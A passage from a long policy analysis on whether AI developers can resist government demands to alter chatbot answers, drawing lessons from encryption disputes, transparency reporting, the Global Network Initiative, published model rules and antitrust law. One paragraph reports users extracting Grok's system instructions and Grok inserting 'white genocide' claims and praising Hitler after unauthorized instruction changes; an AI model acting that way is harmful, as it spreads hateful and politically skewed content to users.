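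If OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused too, the Pentagon might have accepted the two limits, which had been in its contracts with Anthropic for two years without apparent trouble. Or it might have invoked the Defense Production Act against all four companies. The phase-out period and the "very close" email suggest that losing all four would have been difficult for the Pentagon, but they don't show what it would have done.

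The courts quickly protected Anthropic against the broadest measures but hardly protected it against the loss of its military business. They could not have done much more to prevent that loss, since even Lin held that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The disagreement over motive is more worrying for other developers. If refusing a contract term is merely a business decision, as the D.C. Circuit held, then a developer that refuses silently has little First Amendment protection, and one that also explains its refusal in public will have to prove that the explanation, not the refusal, provoked the government. A developer asked to change its model's opinions would have a better argument, because the term it refused would itself concern speech.

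Joint action did help Anthropic in one respect. In deciding whether the government's measures would discourage others from speaking, Lin relied partly on the brief from the trade associations, whose members feared similar treatment, and on one from 38 employees of major AI companies, who said the measures chilled professional debate. Anthropic could not have supplied that evidence by itself, but those who did had not promised one another to refuse anything.

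## What the fights over encryption show

Technology companies have been resisting governments over encryption for more than thirty years, sometimes together. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message never has the key, so it can't produce a readable copy even if a court orders it to.

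Police and intelligence agencies dislike this, and governments have repeatedly asked companies to weaken encryption or work around it. Four of the resulting fights help us judge whether AI developers could resist together.

### A chip with a spare key

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's unique key in two halves, one at its standards institute and one at the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves.

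Nobody had to use the Clipper chip, but the government planned to buy phones that contained it. The government also restricted exports of most other strong encryption, so a company that wanted to sell one secure product worldwide had a reason to choose Clipper. AT&T, which had been preparing a device that used an ordinary published cipher, immediately switched to the government's chip.

Most of the industry objected. Computer companies and civil-liberties groups petitioned the White House together, and when the standards institute asked for public comments, it received more than 300, nearly all hostile. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a flaw, which he described in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The chip sent a block of data with each call so that investigators could find the right key, but it checked the block with a code of only 16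 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed the check without identifying the key, and then make strongly encrypted calls that the police couldn't decrypt.

The administration retreated in July 1994, when Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who was sponsoring a bill to loosen the export rules, that it would look for alternatives to Clipper for computer networks. Few people outside government bought the phones, and by 1996 the chip had been abandoned. Its unpopularity with customers probably mattered as much as the campaign, since a foreign bank had no reason to buy a phone whose key the American government held.

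The government still had its export controls, and it used them to win some concessions. In 1996 Lotus, a software company, got permission to export a stronger version of its Notes program by giving the NSA 24 bits of each 64-bit key. The NSA then had to search only 2⁴⁰ possible keys, which it could manage, while anyone else had to search 2⁶⁴. Later that year IBM and ten other companies formed an alliance to develop "key recovery", the government's new name for spare keys, hoping this would make exporting easier. Some of these companies had jointly opposed Clipper three years earlier and were now building a substitute for it. The government dropped most of the export limits in 2000.

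### The locked phone in San Bernardino

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the county, Farook's employer, had given him, but didn't know the passcode, and the phone might erase itself after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and let the FBI try every passcode by computer. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789.

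Apple could build the tool the government wanted, and told the court that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It objected that the tool would also work on other phones and that other prosecutors would soon ask for it. The Manhattan district attorney said he had 175 locked devices waiting. Apple also argued that computer code is speech, so an order to write code it found objectionable violated the First Amendment.

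The FBI's case was sympathetic because the murderer was dead, only one phone was at issue, and the phone's owner had consented to the search. Even so, Apple's competitors sided with Apple. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and 11 other companies signed one brief, and a second group that included Twitter and Airbnb signed another. They argued mainly that the old statute didn't give courts this power, and that Congress should decide. This was joint petitioning, which antitrust law treats much more leniently than an agreement to refuse. The companies risked little by signing, and any of them might have received the next order.

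No court settled the question. The day before the hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because an outside firm had opened the phone. The department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had gone to court before asking all of its own specialists for help, and that one of them knew of a contractor who was close to a solution. The government no longer needed Apple, so the briefs may have made no difference.

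Apple had already given the FBI the backups that Farook's phone had stored on iCloud, its online storage service, because it held the keys to them. In 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had also dropped a plan to let users fully encrypt their backups after the FBI complained. Reuters couldn't establish that the complaint was the reason, but if it was, the FBI got more by complaining privately than by taking Apple to court publicly.

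### Seven messaging services and one clause

Under Britain's Online Safety Bill, the communications regulator, Ofcom, could order a company to use "accredited technology" to search for child-abuse images, including in encrypted messages. The most likely method was client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. Fines could reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The government did not add the search clause until September 2022, and Signal, a non-profit messaging service, complained that Parliament had barely examined it.

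In April 2023 the heads of seven competing services, including WhatsApp, Signal, Viber and Threema, signed a joint letter asking the government to rewrite the bill. In Threema's *Open Letter to the British Government Regarding the Online Safety Bill*, they argued that scanning everyone's messages was incompatible with end-to-end encryption, and that there could not be a "British internet" or an encryption specific to the UK. They did not threaten in the letter to refuse to comply or to leave the UK, though Signal, WhatsApp and others made those threats separately.

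The government softened its position in September, when a junior minister, Stephen Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, he had earlier written to the Lords that companies had already developed suitable technology. That claim had some basis, since Apple had announced a system for scanning photos in 2021, though it shelved the plan the next year after heavy criticism.

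The companies disagreed about whether they had won. In Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the statement a win and "much better than nothing". Andy Yen of the email service Proton objected that the government would still decide what was feasible, and WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the threat remained. The government denied changing its position, and the clause passed unamended.

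Yen's worry looks better founded three years later. Ofcom finished its guidance on using the power in May 2026, according to a timetable it has kept updating (Ofcom, 2023). On 4 September, the government published the required accuracy standards in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Someone still has to accredit a technology that meets them before Ofcom can order any company to use it. The companies obtained a valuable delay of at least three years, but the power is still law.

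### Britain's secret order to Apple

Apple eventually offered full encryption of backups in December 2022, called Advanced Data Protection. Users who turn it on keep the keys on their devices, so Apple can no longer read their backups, photos or notes. In early 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to keep the ability to provide such data. By most accounts the order covered users anywhere in the world.

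The law forbade Apple to reveal the notice, and the public learned of it in February 2025 from a leak to the Washington Post. Apple and Google told members of the U.S. Congress that they couldn't say whether they had received such orders, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. A gag like this makes joint resistance much harder, because companies can hardly agree on a reply to demands they aren't allowed to tell one another about.

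Two weeks after the leak, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It repeated that it had never built a back door and never would. New users there could no longer choose end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups and photos, but health data, saved passwords and iMessage were still end-to-end encrypted. Apple couldn't switch the feature off for existing users because it didn't have their keys, so it told them they would have to disable it themselves to keep their accounts.

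*Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026) concludes that Apple "effectively complied", though reporters often describe its response as defiance. Martin is largely right about British users. Apple holds the keys to the backups of anyone without the feature, so it can hand them over under a warrant, as the order intended. But Apple withdrew the feature from Britain rather than weaken it, which protected users everywhere else.

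Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The civil-liberties groups Privacy International and Liberty brought their own claims. WhatsApp, which competes with Apple's messaging service, publicly supported Apple and applied to join the litigation, but the tribunal refused in July 2025.

The most effective help came from the US government. President Trump compared the order to something from China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. Bloomberg's *UK Drops Demand for Apple Encryption ‘Backdoor’ on Americans* (2025) reports that she announced in August 2025 that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' data, which removed a source of friction while the two countries were finishing a trade deal. The Home Office then issued a new notice, which the BBC's *Government issues new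 data demand for UK Apple users* describes as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because the circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in the summer of 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Ministers had refused to confirm this for almost two years, citing national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorized newspaper briefings about the notice, so official confirmation would tell criminals little they didn't know. The notice's text remains secret. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal expects to consider whether the notice is lawful, including whether the surveillance statute lets ministers regulate the security features a company sells. Until then, new British users can't turn the feature on.

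The government's reply to the ruling was a version of the democratic objection. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Parliament passed the statute openly, but voters couldn't judge how ministers were using it while the ministers wouldn't admit the notice existed.

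### What carries over to chatbots

Encryption gave companies a clear line to defend. A company either has the key or doesn't, and outside researchers can examine the software to find out. Google and Apple could therefore agree on that line even if they disagreed about almost everything else. Neutrality is harder to define. A chatbot asked to rank presidents on antisemitism could decline, report what historians think, or offer a ranking with its reasons, and a sensible person could defend any of these as neutral. The narrow rule against changing answers about officials at their request is the best available substitute, because it concerns who asked for the change and not whether the answer is fair. But outsiders can't inspect a chatbot to see whether its developer has followed the rule.

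Most independent experts also sided with the companies, because thieves and foreign spies can use a back door too. Ordinary people could understand this argument, and it could persuade even those who trusted their own government entirely. A 1994 law made American telephone companies keep their networks open to wiretaps, and thirty years later hackers linked to China got into systems that carriers used for those wiretaps. But experts were not unanimous, and in 2018 two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued for a way to give the state access.

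Developers would find it harder to make that argument about political answers. If OpenAI changed its ranking to please Missouri, nobody's bank account would be at greater risk, and many of Trump's supporters would regard the new answer as a correction. The closest argument developers could make is that retraining a model changes its answers in every country. That might persuade a foreign government or a business customer, but a developer can usually avoid the problem by giving the model an instruction that applies only locally.

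Messaging companies had said they couldn't weaken encryption in just one country. They were right about conversations, since weakening one person's phone exposes everyone who writes to them. But backups can differ by country, and Apple ended up with a separate British version of iCloud. AI developers can likewise comply in one country at modest cost, so each will be tempted to do so.

Threats to leave worked best for companies that had little to lose. Cathcart pointed out in March 2023 that 98 percent of WhatsApp's users lived outside Britain, and Signal has no shareholders and no selling point except privacy. British ministers also had reason to want WhatsApp to stay, because they use it constantly. The threat is much less believable from a company that earns a great deal in a country or makes its products there. Apple remains in mainland China, where a local company operates iCloud and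 stores users' data inside the country. An AI developer could plausibly withdraw a chatbot from a small market over a censorship law, but OpenAI can't plausibly leave the United States.

Whether a developer gets outside help also depends on which government it resists. The American government pressed Britain on Apple's behalf, much as the German towns backed their merchants in Bruges. An American developer that resists Turkey or India might hope for similar support, but it will get none if it resists the American government.

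None of these companies is known to have promised another that it would refuse. They signed joint letters and briefs, but each decided for itself whether to comply or withdraw. Their experience therefore supports the milder forms of coordination but provides almost no evidence about a formal agreement to refuse. In Britain in 2023, separate public threats seem to have been enough to win a concession, perhaps because each service could see that its rivals had taken the same position.

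### A refusal that needs no courage

The strongest protection in these fights was often a company's inability to comply. In October 2026 an American grand jury demanded information from Signal on four telephone numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). Signal obeyed the law but had almost nothing to hand over. It didn't need allies, and an official couldn't have obtained more data by threatening its contracts.

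This protection lasts only as long as the design is legal. A government that can't get data from a company may order it to redesign its product, as Britain did. The United States may be moving in that direction. In *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, Mullin (2026) warned on 4 December that Congress might attach the STOP CSAM Act to its annual defense legislation. EFF regards the act, a child-protection bill, as a threat to encrypted messaging.

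A hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, offers no comparable protection. OpenAI can always change ChatGPT's answers, and officials know it. Its position is closest to Apple's in the San Bernardino case, because it has to argue that the government may not make it do something it is able to do. Apple argued that an order to write code to help unlock an iPhone was compelled speech. That argument fits a chatbot's political answers even better, but the FBI withdrew before a judge could rule on it in that case.

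A developer could give up some control over its models. It could publish a digital fingerprint of each model and the full text of its instructions, so that users could detect changes, though not prevent them. It could also install a fixed copy on a customer's own computers. Anthropic did roughly this for the Pentagon and afterwards could not alter the model. A newspaper or university with such a copy would still have the original model even if the developer later gave in to an official's demands.

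### Weights that nobody can recall

Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download goes furthest in this direction, and there is a precedent in encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad, where even convicting him would not have retrieved them. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over the export rules and closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

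Open weights are equally hard to retrieve. When Google withdrew consumer access to Gemma after Senator Blackburn's complaint, people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The Commerce Department could not have taken two of Anthropic's models off the market so completely in June 2026 if thousands of people had copies.

But encryption keeps a message from being altered as well as from being read, and nothing comparable protects an open model. Anyone can retrain it, including a government that wants it to give the government's version of history. Retraining can also remove censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on some 300 subjects that China censors, and released the result. Signal protects even users who have never thought about encryption. People who want an uncensored model can often make one, but they have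 to know that they need it, and most people will keep relying on what their usual chatbot tells them.

Releasing a model's weights has other limits. A government can pressure the developer before the release or require a license to publish the weights. A downloaded model also lacks information about later events, so its answers on current politics soon go out of date. And the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, which prevents good corrections as well as bad ones. If Grok's wrong ballot deadlines had come from a downloaded model, xAI could have fixed its own service, but not the copies on other people's computers. The same would be true of a model that encouraged suicide or helped someone build a weapon, which is a strong reason not to release the most capable models merely to resist an attorney general's demands.

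Open weights are therefore the closest equivalent to encryption, but a poor substitute for a developer willing to refuse government demands. They may be more useful as evidence that a developer has changed its service. Suppose Meta AI runs on a model whose weights Meta has released, and the assistant's ranking of presidents changes the week after an official complains. Researchers could ask a downloaded copy of the model the same question. If the copy still gave the old ranking, they would know Meta had changed something in its service and could ask why.

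## What transparency reports and the Global Network Initiative show

Meta would know whether an official had asked for such a change and could tell the public. Shared disclosure of this kind is the mildest of the five forms of coordination. Internet companies have done something similar for sixteen years, so developers can learn from their experience.

### How companies came to publish government demands

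In April 2010 Google put a map online showing how often each government had asked it for users' data or told it to remove content. According to Ross (2026), in *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, Google was the first technology company to publish such a report and gave its membership of the Global Network Initiative as one reason. The map showed a question mark instead of a number for China because, Google explained, Chinese officials regarded censorship demands as state secrets.

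Few companies followed until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about how the agency got data from American internet companies. Customers wanted to know how much their providers had handed over, but the law barred the providers from telling them. Google and Microsoft asked the secret court that approves such surveillance to let them publish totals, claiming a First Amendment right to do so. Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar requests.

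In January 2014 the Justice Department settled with all five, allowing them to publish the number of national-security orders they received in bands of a thousand, or in bands of 250 if they combined every kind of order into one figure. The five competitors had taken the same position in the same court, each in its own name, and all received the same terms. It was a limited victory, since a company that received no orders and one that received 900 would both report "0–999". Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff, explains that American law still restricts what companies may report about these orders, and how and when they may report it.

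According to the think tank New America, only a handful of companies published reports on government requests for user data before Snowden's leaks, but nearly 50 American companies did by mid-2015. That year Congress expressly authorized companies to report on national-security orders. Almost all the major online services then began publishing reports voluntarily, according to New America's *A Spotlight on Transparency* (2020).

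The Lumen database, now at Harvard Law School's library, collects the demands themselves. Companies voluntarily send it copies of requests to take material off the web, and by June 2026 it held more than 75 million. Reading the originals can reveal abuse that totals don't show. In 2022 a Lumen researcher, Shreya Tewari, traced about 34,000 copyright complaints to people who had copied news articles onto fake sites, backdated the copies, and then demanded that Google remove the real articles. But companies can stop sending copies at any time, as Twitter did in April 2023, six months after Elon Musk bought it.

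### What a reader can't learn from a count

X (formerly Twitter) reported about 72,700 legal demands to remove content in the first half of 2024 and acted on about 71 percent of them. In the second half of 2021, before Musk bought it, it received about 47,600 and acted on 51 percent. X may have become more willing to comply, but the percentage would also have risen if governments had sent more demands about fraud, which any owner would have granted. The totals don't separate these explanations, because they count a demand to hide a joke about President Erdoğan the same as a demand to remove an advertisement for stolen credit cards.

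The totals also omit most informal requests. Officials often flag a post as a breach of the platform's own rules, and the platform then removes it as it would after any user's complaint. Ross reports that companies mostly don't count these flags as government demands, even when they would never have noticed the post otherwise. Some companies told her that counting them would be complicated because they would have to rework their internal systems and several people may flag the same post.

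A British case shows how much this can hide. In 2022 London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill music track, and Meta removed it from Instagram on the grounds that it contained a veiled threat. The Oversight Board overturned the removal and learned through a freedom-of-information request that, over twelve months, the police had asked social media companies and streaming services 286 times to review or remove drill-related material. Of these requests, 255 led to removals. Only a small share concerned Meta's platforms, and none was backed by a court order.

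The Oversight Board has asked Meta to report how many government requests allege breaches of Meta's own rules and how many cite national law. It also asked Meta to tell users when it removes their posts because of a government request, which Meta began doing in 2024.

This gap would be even larger for chatbots. Suppose a ministry tells OpenAI that one of ChatGPT's answers about the prime minister is inaccurate. OpenAI has promised accuracy, so it might retrain the model and record the change as a routine improvement. Because OpenAI would not have removed content or obeyed an order, a report built like X's would have no category for the change. Andrew Bailey made a similar complaint in Missouri when he objected that a ranking of presidents disregarded objective facts.

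### Whether reporting changes anyone's behavior

Nobody seems to have measured whether governments ask for less, or companies grant less, after a company starts to report the demands it receives. This would be hard to measure well. Demands usually rise because a service gains users, and a company that decides to publish demands may decide to resist more of them at the same time. A large company could help by starting to report in ten countries this year and ten more next year, so that researchers could compare the two groups.

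Most of the evidence comes from people who produce or use transparency reports. Ross describes a call in which Global Network Initiative members and outside experts discussed them. Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani digital-rights group, cites company reports in court cases over officials' misuse of their power to make demands. Paradigm Initiative uses them to assess African governments' requests for data. One company changed how it collects and stores users' data, partly because its records showed that government demands were getting broader.

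These people have a stake in the reports, but the last example suggests that reporting can help even if nobody outside the company reads the reports. To publish a count, a company must keep a log, so an employee who would otherwise have quietly agreed to an official's request has to write it down. That may matter more than publicity, since some companies on the call said they hear little from civil society after publishing.

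### A club that began with a scandal

The Global Network Initiative grew out of American companies' behavior in China. In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used his Yahoo account to send a foreign website the Chinese censors' instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities information that helped convict him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Microsoft took down a Chinese journalist's blog at the end of 2005, and weeks later Google opened a censored search engine for China. Members of Congress berated all three at a hearing in February 2006, and the companies replied that they had to obey local law.

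They then negotiated for more than two years with human-rights groups, academics and investors, and launched the Initiative and its principles in October 2008. Members promise to protect their users' expression and privacy when a government makes a demand that conflicts with international standards. This commitment includes getting the demand properly documented, interpreting it narrowly, challenging it if it is disproportionate, and keeping a record. For AI, the Global Network Initiative adds that companies should decide beforehand what they will do when a government won't put its demand in writing. This rule is useful against jawboning, because an official who would complain by phone about the president's ranking may not want to sign a letter making the same complaint.

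The principles don't oblige members to refuse government demands. *GNI ALF 2024 on Global Dynamics in Govt Demands of Tech* (Prabu and Ross, 2024) summarizes a November 2024 forum where Google's Alex Walden said the company balances the principles against complying with state mandates so that it can keep operating. She argued that offering a service at all is part of Google's commitment to free expression, and said the company is as open as it can be when it complies. This position is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify nearly any concession that doesn't make the service worthless.

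Independent assessors periodically examine each company, originally every two years, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Initiative's board then decides whether the company is trying in good faith to carry out the principles. In the first three rounds, every company passed.

Six members of the Global Network Initiative, including Google and Meta, completed assessments in 2025. The initiative's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026) describes how Google has placed its human-rights council inside a larger compliance council, and how Meta's staff can take a difficult case up to the chief executive. Assessors recommended that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, write down standard procedures for answering governments, and that Zoom create a dedicated human-rights team under a senior manager. All this helps the companies improve, but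 it concerns procedures, so a reader can't learn from it what Google decided to do about a letter like Bailey's.

Human-rights groups have criticized the Initiative from the start. Amnesty International took part in the early talks but declined to join because it thought the principles were too weak. EFF, a founding member, left in October 2013 because the Snowden documents suggested that the companies couldn't speak honestly, even in private meetings, about what the American government had made them do. EFF's criticism is the most relevant to AI developers, because a forum for comparing demands is of little use if companies are barred from discussing the most serious ones.

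The Initiative has 125 members of all kinds, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They include Google, Meta and Microsoft, but apparently not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Three of the four companies that received the Missouri letters therefore belonged to an organization for resisting illegitimate government demands. None of the three publicly objected, together or separately, even though the official had already published his demand. They may have followed the Initiative's principles in private by reading the letter narrowly and sending nothing.

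They can't have been surprised by what Bailey wanted. At the 2024 forum, less than eight months before his letters, Meta's Alex Warofka predicted that governments would demand that models stop producing criticism of them. He thought these demands would be harder to resist than demands about social media posts, which clearly belong to the users who wrote them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, pointed out that governments also influence the tests developers use to decide whether a model is "safe". Because these tests are opaque, outsiders may not notice a political restriction in them.

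Abdalla describes a call two years later on which members were still sharing their experiences of such demands. CDT's Matt O'Shaughnessy observed that a developer can reduce its exposure to demands for users' data by storing less, since it can hand over only what it has kept. Developers have no similar way to reduce their exposure to demands about their models' outputs.

### What AI developers and governments disclose now

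OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on government requests for users' prompts and the model's replies. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that each company gives the number of requests, the number it complied with and the number of accounts affected. OpenAI also has a published policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. The policy describes how the company evaluates these requests, including their effect on human rights. Under the policy, OpenAI may tell affected users about a request unless the law forbids it.

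Both companies borrowed this format from email and social media, where the main danger was police reading users' messages. They report very little about officials who want a model to answer differently. Ross found that transparency reports don't seem to include a category for demands to change training data or an AI system's guardrails, so readers can't tell how many such demands OpenAI received last year, if any.

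In 2026 the Oversight Board, of which Asare-Kyei is a member, sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. It chose countries that often make demands of social media companies and have workable disclosure laws. The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to get users' prompts or models' responses, to have a model produce or withhold specific information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal basis and examples. None of the agencies provided the information.

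| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil; Germany's Federal Network Agency; three ministries in India; the UK's Home Office and Ofcom |
| Answering would cost too much | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| No relevant policy, and neither confirms nor denies holding the rest | London's Metropolitan Police |
| Commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property | India's Election Commission |
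| No formal response | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

Twelve of the 16 gave the first reply, and for many of them it may be true. A data-protection agency, for example, has little reason to care how a chatbot describes the president. But one of the three Indian ministries was the IT ministry, which had issued its two public advisories on AI models in March 2024. The ministry may have read the Board's questions as covering only private requests to particular companies. If so, an agency can put considerable pressure on developers and still truthfully say it has nothing to disclose.

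The Metropolitan Police's reply is a step backward, since the same force gave the Board its figures on drill music in 2022. The force cited national security and the risk to investigations, which are better reasons for withholding details than for refusing to say whether any requests exist. India's Election Commission claimed that its information was commercially confidential, but this does not necessarily mean that the information exists, since officials sometimes use such exemptions as stock phrases.

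In June 2014 the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 23 governments that included Britain and Germany, called on all governments to promote transparency about content takedown notices and promised to do so itself, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Getting Specific About Transparency, Privacy, and Free Expression Online*. Twelve years later, companies are still more likely than governments to disclose this information. In the United States, the JAWBONE Act would change that by requiring federal agencies to log their contacts with AI providers about expression. If the companies also kept logs, outsiders could compare the two and ask about any contact that appeared in only one.

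### What a common report would need

The Oversight Board wants developers to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to repeated checks after release. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure has made the model refuse or influenced its answer, and to name the country and the restriction. Business customers would get similar information in the model's documentation.

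Notices to users are valuable because, as CDT (2022) argues about online content generally, they let people challenge a demand and show how governments get material restricted. They could also help in court, where chatbot users would otherwise struggle to trace a changed answer to an official. But whether a developer can provide them depends on how it made the change. A filter that blocks a question for users in Thailand can easily display a line about Thai law. If the developer instead trained the model to be reluctant to answer, there is no separate step that could trigger a notice, so the developer would have to publish a standing list of such changes.

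A shared format has some precedent. The Open Technology Institute and Berkman Klein Center's *The Transparency Reporting Toolkit* gave companies a template for reporting requests for user data. SMEX's *Joint statement from civil society to technology companies for expanded transparency reports*, which a coalition of digital-rights groups issued in 2015, went further and asked companies to share notes on how they handle requests from the same countries and to try to act uniformly. A report on output demands would need different fields. Microsoft could have filled them in for the Missouri letter like this:

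| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and when | Missouri's attorney general, 9 July 2025 |
| How | By letter (a meeting or telephone call would also count) |
| Legal authority | A state consumer-protection statute, but no binding order |
| What the official wanted | Documents, and an explanation of a ranking of presidents |
| Threats or rewards | A reference to the company's federal immunity |
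| What the company did | Complied, complied in part or refused, and why |
| What it changed | Training data, later training, system instructions, a filter, a safety test or nothing |
| Where the change applies | One state, one country or everywhere |
| Whom it told | Users, business customers or nobody |

Companies would find the sixth and seventh rows the hardest to fill in honestly. A developer that changes an answer after an official complains will usually have another reason available, such as a plan to improve how the model handles politics. The report should therefore list every change to the disputed answers within, say, three months of the demand, whatever the developer thinks caused it. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* recommends involving AI safety staff when a company assesses a demand. Those staff could also help fill in these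 rows, since a lawyer may not know which filters the engineers adjusted.

Developers would also have to decide which communications with officials to report, since the two talk constantly and a log of every remark would be useless. A workable rule is to report any communication in which an official asks for a different answer from a model, or complains about an existing one, on a subject other than the company's own business. Developers would have to delay publishing some entries, such as warnings about dangerous prompts. Where a gag order forbids an entry, the company could at least publish which countries' laws might prevent it from reporting.

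Companies usually publish transparency reports every six months or every year, but Anthropic had three days to answer the Pentagon's ultimatum. Developers would have to publish a demand within days for competitors facing the same one to learn of it while still deciding how to respond. Prompt publication would make the demand common knowledge, but not any developer's willingness to refuse it.

A company that is alone in publishing government demands takes a risk, because officials may see it as defiance. If every developer publishes every demand under a rule they all announced beforehand, an official has less reason to single one out. This is the main argument for *shared* disclosure over separate disclosure. But shared disclosure could also help officials apply pressure. If a table showed that Google granted most of a government's requests and OpenAI granted few, a minister could use it to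 decide which company to press next and what to say.

Shared disclosure would help most against demands that governments make in private. Bailey announced his letters himself, so a joint report would have added only how each company responded, which the public still doesn't know.

### Published rules as a baseline

Outsiders need to know what officials demand, and they also need to notice when a model's behavior changes. Published rules for how models should behave can help with the latter. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it many times since. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both documents cover political questions. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own, and Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information and generally not to volunteer opinions on contested issues.

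A developer that gives in to an official can either revise its published rules or leave them alone and change the model. If it revises the rules, anyone can compare the old and new versions and see when the change appeared. If it changes only the model, the model will no longer behave as the company has promised. That creates a legal risk in the United States, because a company that secretly departs from its published description of a product is easier to accuse of deception than one that never described it. OpenAI has gone a little further, promising in a September 2025 revision of its rules to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws.

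xAI's experience shows that publication can work for system instructions. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without permission. The company then started publishing them. When Grok praised Hitler in July, outsiders could see that xAI responded by deleting a line that had encouraged politically incorrect claims. No government is known to have asked for any of these changes, but people would have spotted a clumsy instruction from an official in the same way.

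Detecting a change in training takes statistics, because a model doesn't give the same answer every time. Suppose a chatbot puts Trump last in 60 percent of its rankings, and after an official complains the true figure falls to 30 percent. A tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm needs about 42 rankings from before the change and 42 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. If the figure falls only to 50 percent, the tester needs nearly 390 of each. Both samples are easy to collect. But someone who runs this test every week will get two or three false alarms a year on each question, so they should repeat a surprising result before accusing anyone.

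The bigger problem is that the rules are too general to settle the cases that matter. If ChatGPT stopped ranking presidents after a letter from Missouri, OpenAI could correctly say that both ranking them and declining to were consistent with the Model Spec. To be useful here, the rules would have to specify what the model does when someone asks it to rank politicians, and commit the company to not changing this at an official's request. No developer could write down every such case, but the ones officials complain about are fairly predictable.

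Published rules also cover only some models. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the generally available versions of Claude, so a government agency or another customer with a specialized version may get different behavior. And a company can revise its rules whenever it likes. Publishing the rules makes a change more visible, and so more embarrassing, but doesn't prevent it.

Officials can also use the rules against the company that published them, as the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Claude's constitution showed. After that ruling, a developer may make its rules vaguer or keep them private. It would have less reason to do so if all its competitors published similarly detailed rules, because an agency that objected to publishing such rules at all would have no developer left to buy from.

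## What antitrust law allows competitors to do together

Published rules protect developers best if all developers publish them, but antitrust enforcers are wary when competitors all do the same thing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes, so civil suits would be a greater risk for developers who resisted a government together. Customers can sue for three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, and one of them may have made the demand that the developers resisted.

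### Acting alike without agreeing

A company breaks Section 1 only by agreeing with someone else. If Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta each independently refused the demands in the Missouri attorney general's letter, they broke no antitrust law, even if each guessed that the others would refuse too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had alleged too little to suggest an agreement.

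But competitors can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a group of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Court allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and took part. If OpenAI publicly proposed to the other three companies that all four refuse Missouri, and all four then did, a plaintiff would cite this case.

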